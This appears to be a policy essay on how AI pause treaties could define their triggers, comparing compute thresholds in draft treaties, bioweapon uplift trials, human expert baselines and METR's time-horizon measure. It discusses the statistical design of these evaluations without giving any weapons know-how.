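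The two sentences that govern the pause put the burden of proof on different sides. One states that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". The other requires states to pause development if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk". If an institute tests a half-trained model and cannot tell whether it is dangerous, it is not convinced that the model is safe, but it has not determined that the risk is unacceptable either. The treaty does not settle whether training may continue in that case.

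Institutes will probably be in doubt most of the time. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A developer could use the second point to dispute almost any alarming result. The treaty would be much stronger if it kept only the demand that institutes be convinced a system is safe, and treated doubt as a reason to pause.

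Choosing a judge is another difficulty, because some tests require access to a model's inner workings, and institutes may get that access only for models that companies develop in their own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect institutes to accept one another's results. The American institute would then largely decide whether American companies had to pause, and its Chinese counterpart would do the same in China. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China did not yet have an official national institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did the work of one.

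A framework convention that Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024 uses no numerical triggers, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Development above a "tolerable" level of risk could take place only in a joint international laboratory. Above an "unacceptable" level, it would stop until "adequate safety and control mechanisms" became available. This wording is the closest to what people fear, but the judges would have to decide almost entirely what it means.

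### The 2023 compute cap and its "large concentrations"

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, an early draft written by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, sets two compute thresholds. Above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards". Above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit an AI system's "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use".

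The words "possession and use" make this ban broader than MIRI's, which allows people to keep running existing models. Read literally, the 2023 treaty would have outlawed GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, which had already taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The draft also counts only 32-bit operations, whereas MIRI's uses 16-bit equivalents or the plain total. The 10^24 figure therefore means different things in the two texts, and a developer who trains with numbers shorter than 32 bits could argue that the 2023 treaty does not count those operations.

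A separate clause prohibits human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", regardless of how much computing they use. This clause could cover a dangerous model that stayed under the cap. The treaty defines human-level AI by reference to human performance on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", but doesn't specify which tasks or which humans. It also only commits its parties to negotiate about creating an agency, so at first each government would decide for itself whether a model had reached human level.

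The reporting requirement was supposed to be measurable, but critics noticed that it obliges states to report "large concentrations of advanced hardware" without defining a large concentration. The treaty's definition of advanced hardware covers chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold, which excludes very little, since a single H100 at full speed performs 10^21 operations in about twelve days. The requirement therefore depends on the word "large", and a government that did not want to report a data centre could claim it was not large. MIRI's definition of a cluster fills this gap, but it needs half a page of technical conditions that someone has to keep up to date.

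Another objection concerned Miotti and Wasil's suggestion elsewhere that a multinational consortium could develop models above the cap. An early critic replied that if nobody knows how to build such systems safely, it makes no difference who builds them. Scholefield and colleagues also leave out any exemption for an international research institute.

### Other quantities a treaty could count

Total operations are only one possible measure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls on chips that would prevent training beyond a limit, and compare the quantities that could set it off:

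- the total FLOP of a training run;
- the speed of a cluster, in operations per second;
- the rate at which chips exchange data with their memory;
- arithmetic intensity, which is the speed of calculation divided by that memory rate;
- the speed of the connections between chips;
- the results of capability evaluations.

Memory and connection speeds matter because chips often sit idle while they wait for data, so two clusters with the same theoretical speed can differ greatly in what they can train. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider these measures useful for secondary checks, but too complex and variable for a clear trigger. MIRI's draft gives them a similar supporting role, since its definition of a cluster also refers to total memory and connection speed.

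They reject capability evaluations as the trigger because no test can cover a failure that nobody has thought of. That leaves limits on total training operations and on computing speed, which a drafter has to set together. According to the paper, proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^20 operations a second for speed. A cluster running just under that speed limit would pass the training limit in about 28 hours, so the speed limit alone would give inspectors hardly any time to react.

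Other drafts combine the two more carefully. ControlAI's brief for governments has no figures, but its full plan, *A Narrow Path*, does. Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan's ban as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 operations a second for speed, so even the fastest legal cluster would need about three years to reach the training limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the same training limit but allows ten times the speed, which shortens the time to about four months.

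The Pause Button paper uses evaluations to adjust the compute limit. Testers would run a broad set of capability tests on new models. If models trained at a limit of 10^25 FLOP scored 70 (an invented score) and a later model scored 70 with only 2 × 10^24, regulators would lower the limit to match. They wouldn't need to say which capability is dangerous, only to notice that the same performance now takes less compute. The method does require agreement on the tests, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because evaluations are still imprecise.

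### Who can move the number

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give a compute threshold, while the other four concentrate on verification and leave it open. The four thresholds above which training becomes illegal range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. MIRI's agreement would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3. A 2023–24 draft by Tolga Bilge would have let only a joint international laboratory train it, as with any model between 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would not have required a licence for DeepSeek-V3 on the basis of its training compute, since licensing starts at 10^25 FLOP.

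These drafts all use the amount of computing as a proxy for danger, so they differ on how much danger a given amount represents. Nobody can calculate the right figure, so the procedure for changing it matters almost as much as the figure itself.

MIRI's two draft treaties show how much the procedure for changing the limits can matter. In both, the agency's director-general can change the limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the earlier version, six votes are enough for approval if only the minimum of ten council members attend. In the later version, the United States and China must both agree. Under that rule, if a new training method made models dangerous at 10^23 FLOP, the director-general could tighten the limit immediately, but either government could restore the old one after 30 days by withholding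 its approval. The benefit is that neither government can loosen the limit alone. The agency would also test new models to see whether the limits need changing.

Deciding when to raise or remove a limit is a separate problem, which Finke (2026) examines in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A good condition for relaxing a treaty should reflect whether the risk has fallen, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. These aims usually conflict. MIRI suggests requiring an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, which is relevant to the risk, but parties could disagree about what counts as a consensus. The 2023 treaty would let its future agency lift the moratorium on "compelling evidence" of safety, which is just as open to dispute. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and companies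 could spend the wait preparing to race.

Finke recommends combining a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This postpones the hardest drafting until people know more, but governments would sign without knowing what would end the limit. Companies that want it to end would also have years to lobby the organisation that writes the conditions.

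| Draft | Numbers | Left to words | Who decides | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty (2023) | Regulation above 10^21 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | "Large concentrations" of hardware; human-level AI | Each state, until the parties create an agency | Yearly conference of the parties; later the agency |
| If Anyone Builds It | Reporting above 10^22, bans above 10^23 (post-training) and 10^24; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours | International agency under a 15-member council | Agency proposes, council majority approves; emergency changes last 30 days |
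| Scher and colleagues | The same four | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours; which research to restrict | Technical agency, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Agency changes it unless either country vetoes; emergency changes last 30 days |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold for audits, with no figure | "Unacceptable risk" | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing a pause | Institutes revise it |
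| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP cited as an initial ceiling | Choice of capability tests; size of the safety margin | Regulators | Expert panel, guided by capability tests |

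## Can "meaningful" help be measured?

Treaty drafters limit computing because they have no direct measure of danger. Researchers have come closer to measuring one danger, help with building weapons, by running uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who do not. Most examples come from biology, but a red line on cyberattacks or persuasion raises the same measurement problem.

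Company policies have relied heavily on qualitative wording. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, quotes three early examples: OpenAI's policy covered a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to anyone with basic training, Google's covered one capable of "significantly enabling" a non-expert, and Anthropic's covered one that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, the phrase "meaningful uplift" correctly identifies a risk but lacks the "quantitative operationalization needed for consistent enforcement".

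### An uplift trial, step by step

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, ran the largest and longest laboratory trial of this kind up to that point. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how it worked. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

To stand in for attackers, the researchers recruited 153 adults in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI models and 76 to a group without, so that any large difference in results would probably come from the models.

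The group without models could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models.

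Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory exercises that together model the production of a virus and serve as a legal substitute for the real task. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions.

Staff checked each sample against a fixed pass mark without knowing which group it came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core exercises. Even in this careful design, the researchers cut one pass mark to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended, though before they learned who had been in which group.

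Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core exercises (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be chance. But Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%.

The results for the individual exercises were slightly different, with people who had models doing better on four of the five. On one exercise, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference met the standard. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all five exercises and estimated that AI made success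 on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Ratios and differences

A trial of this kind gives two success rates, one with the model and one without it. People commonly calculate uplift either as a ratio, the first rate divided by the second, or as a difference, the first rate minus the second in percentage points. The invented results below show how much these two measures can differ.

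| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2.5× | 3 points |
| 25% | 62.5% | 2.5× | 37.5 points |
| 60% | 80% | 1.3× | 20 points |

A rule that halts development when a model doubles the success rate would stop the models in the top two rows, while a rule that halts it at a gain of 10 percentage points would stop those in the bottom two. If 1,000 people made the attempt, the model in the top row would add 30 successes and the one in the middle row 375, although both double the success rate.

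A ratio is useful for estimating how much more often a rare event will happen, because it multiplies the existing rate, while a difference is better for counting the extra successes among a known number of attempts. Ratios become unstable when few people succeed. In Active Site's trial the ratio was 0.79, which makes it look as if the models hindered participants, but two more completions in the AI group would have raised it to about 1.2.

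Anthropic relied mainly on a ratio when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy weapons capable of mass casualties. To test this, the company gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

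In its threat analysis, Anthropic judged that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. The control group scored 25% on average and the Claude Opus 4 group scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53×. A third group, using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70×. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the cutoff to rule out the higher risk level and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

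No model could have reached the 5× cutoff in this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and even a perfect score would be only a fourfold improvement. Anthropic also gave an alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If it means a difference of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached that either, because the largest possible difference was 75. On that reading, a model can reach either cutoff only if the control group averages 20% or less. Recruiting more capable people for the control group can therefore make a model look safer.

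The groups were also very small for such a fine distinction. If one member of a ten-person control group had scored 30 points lower, the control average would have fallen to 22% and the uplift would have been about 2.9×, above the line. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and the 2.53× is only a ratio of rubric scores, so it doesn't show that anyone with Claude would have succeeded.

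### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

Another trial from the same period, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a larger effect, though all the work took place on a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex experiments and worked on biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87.

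This trial and Active Site's both used models from around mid-2025, but their results differ for several reasons. The simplest is that a written answer can earn partial credit, while a laboratory procedure fails if any step fails. Physical skill also matters. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

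The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND to re-examine the participants' conversations and notebooks. For one exercise, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of these succeeded. Lack of manual skill therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

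Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on photographs of their work. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. An attacker who handed the digital parts of a task to a model might do better than these trials suggest.

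*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also says that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials with novices could underestimate how much AI helps a dangerous group of users.

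As evidence for a halt trigger, a laboratory trial is closer to the harm than a planning trial, but slower. Luca Righetti, a senior author on Active Site's study, discusses the delay in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. Righetti suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the faster tests, but says this makes sense only where companies can reverse a release decision, for instance by tightening a model's safeguards later. Halting development is a harder case, because the developer may have trained a more capable successor before the results arrive.

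### Newer trials and the choice of comparison

The most systematic attempt to define "material" uplift is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and separately defines who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the exercise includes, and how to decide whether the model helped. Participants in the biological part needed at least one college course in the life sciences but could not have a degree in them.

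The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first wrote an attack plan without a model and revised it with one the next day, the second worked without a model throughout, and the third had the model from the start. This design distinguishes a model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

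The instructions in some model-assisted plans earned ratings equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A rule based on expert-level instructions and a rule based on uplift could therefore give different results for the same model. Gupta and colleagues require material uplift to be statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation, and "of meaningful magnitude". Because the definition itself uses the word "meaningful", applying it still requires a cutoff for size. Statistical significance cannot replace that cutoff, since a large enough trial can detect a tiny effect.

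The newest trial compares one AI model with another. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small test in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. The comparison group used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, because Reflection wanted to know how much risk its own model would add to what people could already get. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Even a large and careful version would answer a different question from Active Site's. If Kimi K3 already gave novices a lot of help, Beam could give them just as much and show no uplift.

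Other developers use different baselines. In its threat model for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured success against the tools available in 2023, while Gupta and colleagues compare with public tools such as an ordinary search engine. A baseline frozen in 2023 prevents each new model from raising the baseline and making the next one look harmless, but it no longer reflects the tools people have. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that real-world data on attacks without AI will become harder to obtain as AI spreads into ordinary work, so trials with recruited participants may be the only source of a baseline. These trials are also getting harder to run. Active Site had to block AI on its devices and its network, and four of the 76 people in the group without models still reported using AI occasionally.

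### From a trial to a real attack

The last step is to estimate what a trial result means outside the trial. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that there is no agreed method for this. One approach combines the measured uplift with the number of people who might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try, and their chance of success in real conditions. All of these are hard to know. A trial also removes obstacles that an attacker would face, such as finding a laboratory, obtaining materials and deciding what to make. Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in its tests translates to the real world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model.

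Another approach is to ask forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before Active Site published its results, including specialists in biosecurity and virology and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the group without AI and 27% of the group with it would complete the core exercises, so most respondents expected far more uplift than the trial found.

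The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or costs $1 trillion. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. In a follow-up survey, they considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold uplift raised the median outbreak forecast to 0.7%, a little more than double the original.

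The forecast risk rose by much less than uplift. This is plausible because laboratory skill is only one barrier to an attack, and the forecast also covers accidents in existing laboratories. But forecasts are judgements, and these forecasters had just misjudged the trial. Their forecast gives a regulator reason to think that a fivefold result matters, but little confidence about the size of its effect on risk.

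### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky tried to write capabilities that would be specific enough to test. He calls them tripwires, and an AI model that reaches one would need strong and possibly costly precautions, including a delay to development if necessary. His six candidates are the ability to:

- advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- help a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
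- raise the cyber capabilities of such a state dramatically;
- speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws dramatically;
- make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective;
- automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

He chose threats with a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The distinction between basic and advanced weapons resembles one in Anthropic's later policy, under which Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with existing kinds of weapons but not with new ones.

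The first tripwire's full wording is more precise than the company phrases. It describes a user with a college education, a moderate amount of time and money, and no deep expertise. To trigger it, a model must advise this person as well as a human expert could, so that they have "a substantial chance of succeeding". This defines the population and part of the comparison, but not the success rate.

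Karnofsky then describes an ideal experiment in which determined people would try to produce and release a weapon with the model's help. Researchers would see whether they often succeeded and whether they outperformed a control group. Nobody could run this experiment, so testers would use safe laboratory exercises of similar difficulty. Requiring both a high success rate and an advantage over the control group avoids one weakness of ratios, because a model that raised success from 2% to 5% would pass despite its 2.5-fold uplift. But the model would also pass if thousands of people were trying, when a 5% success rate could be far too high.

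Karnofsky uses the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests that someone could run within about a year. He argues that if a model does well on one, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, because no remaining practical test could show otherwise. Cheaper tests can rule out danger, since a model that fails an easy step would presumably fail the whole task. Relying on them was a sensible way to save money in 2024. According to Righetti's post for METR, models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies used for this purpose, so those tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones.

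The same approach works outside biology, sometimes with better units. For persuasion, researchers can measure what it costs to change one vote with traditional campaigning and with AI. For AI research, Karnofsky proposes the pace of progress in 2022–2024 as a baseline. Where a tripwire needs a number, he gives an example and invites adopters to adjust it to their own tolerance for risk. That makes sense for a voluntary policy, but if each company could adjust the number in a binding rule, each would have a different rule. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, although his proposal would leave those companies less room for interpretation than their own policies did.

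### Four choices that a number doesn't settle

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Basic internet | Written weapons plan | 63% against 25%, or 2.53× |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Internet without AI | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16× as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Internet without AI | Laboratory exercises | 5.2% against 6.6%, or 0.79× |
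| Gupta and colleagues | People with some college science | Search engine | Attack plans in four weapons categories | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Reflection | Small group of novices | Kimi K3 | Written plan | Not statistically significant |

The trials by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic and Active Site all tested models of roughly the same generation, but only the first would have triggered a halt under a treaty that stopped development at an uplift above 2.8×. A 2.8× threshold therefore determines very little unless the treaty also specifies the trial.

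Choosing whom to test requires a judgement about whom to worry about. Anthropic's threat model included people with undergraduate science degrees, but the Amazon study would have excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree. Evidence can help researchers choose a task, since repeated trials may show how well planning scores predict laboratory success. But it will not settle the choice, because nobody can check planning scores or laboratory results against an actual attack.

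The right baseline depends on whether the rule should limit the risk that one model adds or the combined risk from all models. Limiting the combined risk makes more sense for an industry-wide halt, and it requires a baseline without AI.

The multiple depends on how much risk people will accept. If the forecasters are right that a fivefold laboratory uplift would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%, someone still has to decide whether the extra 0.4 percentage points justify halting development and delaying its benefits. In three of the five trials above, an AI developer made these choices itself or with a contractor. A regulator who wanted the trial's result to bind the developer would have to settle all four choices before the trial began.

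## Should the line be set by human experts or by an absolute score?

Uplift trials take months, so a treaty body that has to judge every new model will also need a quicker test, in which the model answers questions or completes tasks on its own. The body must decide which result stops development. It can set a fixed score, such as 80% of the questions correct, or it can also test human experts and draw the line at their level.

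### What each line tells a treaty body

A fixed score is easier to administer. Testers need only the questions and the model, and two laboratories that follow the same procedure should get nearly the same result. But a percentage alone doesn't show how dangerous a model is, because its meaning depends on the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that most people find easy, so a model that scores 97% on it still misses some easy questions. On a hard virology test, a model that scores 45% might do better than most virologists.

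An absolute score has meaning only when compared with something outside the test, such as the scores of people with known skills, the scores of earlier models whose effects are familiar, or the results of an uplift trial that measured what people achieved with a model at that level. Without such a comparison, a treaty body has no reason to choose 80% over 60% or 95%.

Comparing a model with experts shows whether it has knowledge that was previously scarce. This matters for weapons because virologists take years to train and few of them would help an attacker. The Virology Capabilities Test makes this comparison by testing models and virologists on practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. A model that matches the virologists may give every user something close to a specialist's advice. Models already beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies have used, as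 Righetti noted, so a halt set at expert level on those tests would have taken effect by now.

A system can outperform experts without being dangerous, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic, and a model well below expert level could be dangerous if patient tutoring is all a novice needs to cause harm. Comparing models with experts also assumes that a test score indicates other abilities, as it does for people. Someone who does well in a virology exam can usually do many other things that virologists do, because human abilities tend to go together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI models' abilities also go together, but in a different pattern. A model can therefore match specialists on the test and lack skills that every specialist has.

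### How testers build a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline: how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Each of these details can raise or lower the experts' score, and so change the score a model needs to count as better than them. A developer without a baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.

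A line set by human experts depends most obviously on which experts are chosen. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. In its human comparison group, 74.4% of people held doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. It also matched each person to questions in their own subfield. A botanist answering questions about viruses will probably do badly, and a baseline full of such mismatches would make an ordinary model look expert and trigger a halt too early.

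Pay and preparation also affect how high a bar human experts set. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It paid each person to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting the task. An unpaid volunteer who rushed through the same task would set a much lower bar.

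The tools people are allowed to use can also change the result. *SciPredict* had experts answer the questions from their own knowledge and then again with background material the researchers had selected, and it tested the models both ways too. One expert can therefore have two scores, so a treaty that refers to "expert level" has to specify which one counts.

Many human baselines also come from very few people. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 reasoning questions that need only high-school knowledge, the human average is 83.7%, but only nine people took the test. Its makers used to point out that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed out the claim. Even when they made it, the human average would have been below Claude Fable's score if one of the nine had scored 20 points lower.

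Outsiders cannot always check such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 with the full STREAM standard. Developers disclosed many recommended details inconsistently, and some others were missing from all three reports.

### Ten experts and a model that scores 45%

Suppose ten virologists take a test and average 40%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely their scores spread) of 15 points. Their average is only an estimate of what virologists in general would score. The margin of error for a 95% interval is 15 divided by the square root of ten, multiplied by 2.26 (the factor for ten people), which gives 10.7 points either way. The true average for all virologists therefore plausibly lies between about 29% and 51%.

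A model that scores 45% beats the average of these ten people. But virologists in general might average 48%, so the claim that the model is "above expert level" is unproved. The model's score is uncertain too, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way on a test of 100 questions.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of experts, assuming their scores follow a bell curve whose average and spread stay the same.

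| Experts tested | 95% interval for the average expert | Likely score of the best expert tested |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% to 59% | 57% |
| 10 | 29% to 51% | 63% |
| 40 | 35% to 45% | 72% |

A treaty has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If development halts only when a model is demonstrably better than the average expert, the cutoff is the top of the interval, which is 51% with ten experts and 59% with five. A developer that pays for the baseline would then gain from recruiting as few experts as possible. If the developer instead has to demonstrate that its model is worse than the average expert, the cutoff is the bottom of the interval. Increasing the sample from five experts to ten raises that cutoff from 21% to 35%, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger sample.

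### Average expert or best expert

"Better than experts" can also mean better than the best expert. In the example, a model that scores 45% would beat about 63% of virologists, but the best of the ten would probably score around 63%, far above the model.

*TasteVal* has at least two people attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its expert baseline. This makes sense for testing whether AI can replace leading researchers. But the best attempts on different tasks can come from different people, so the overall baseline may be higher than any one person could reach.

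The best score is also a poor basis for a treaty limit because it rises with the number of people tested, as the last column of the table shows. A developer could raise the limit by recruiting more experts, even if they were no more skilled on average than the first ten. The average doesn't have this problem, since a larger sample only makes it more precise.

For weapons advice, the average expert's level is also closer to the point where a model becomes dangerous. An ordinary virologist's help would already greatly benefit an untrained attacker, so a treaty that halted development only once a model beat the world's best virologist would probably do so too late.

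### When the experts use AI themselves

*TasteVal*'s experts had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This separated the judgement the researchers wanted to measure from the coding that AI now does for many scientists. It also means that their baseline is no longer the performance of people working alone.

As in an uplift trial, letting the comparison group use AI raises the line with almost every model release, because experts with access to the newest model can match it by copying its answers. Banning all AI help avoids this, but the comparison becomes more artificial every year, because researchers who rarely work without AI may do badly when they have to.

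A treaty body can avoid the problem by fixing the baseline, as Anthropic did with the tools of 2023. It would test a large number of experts once, early on and without AI. If 40 virologists average 40%, the treaty can set a limit of 40% on that test, and inspectors can apply it like any other fixed score. The limit remains meaningful because everyone knows which people it represents. The method works only for questions that the experts have already answered, so the body should collect human scores for many more questions than it needs at first.

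### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is a single number based on how long tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time.

To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time:

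P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and α sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative α of 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may need far less than 12 hours to finish a task at that level. The agent also can't do every 12-hour job, because the horizon is measured on self-contained tasks whose results a program can check. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

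A treaty body would find this unit attractive because it is intuitive and, unlike a percentage, has no fixed maximum. Lewis notes that METR and others seem to favour one month of human work as a milestone.

The weakness is that the length of a task depends on who does it. METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. A treaty limit of 40 hours could therefore mean a week's work for an outsider or half a day's for the staff.

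*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR can therefore measure how fast the horizon grows much better than it can tell whether a given model has passed 40 hours, which is what a treaty limit depends on.

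### The tasks ran out in 2026

A time horizon has no maximum in theory, but testers need tasks long enough to measure it. In January 2026 METR's collection included 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the leading model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A treaty that halted development at 24 hours would have been no help at that point, because the estimate was half the limit but the interval extended to almost three times it. In May, METR added a warning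 to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

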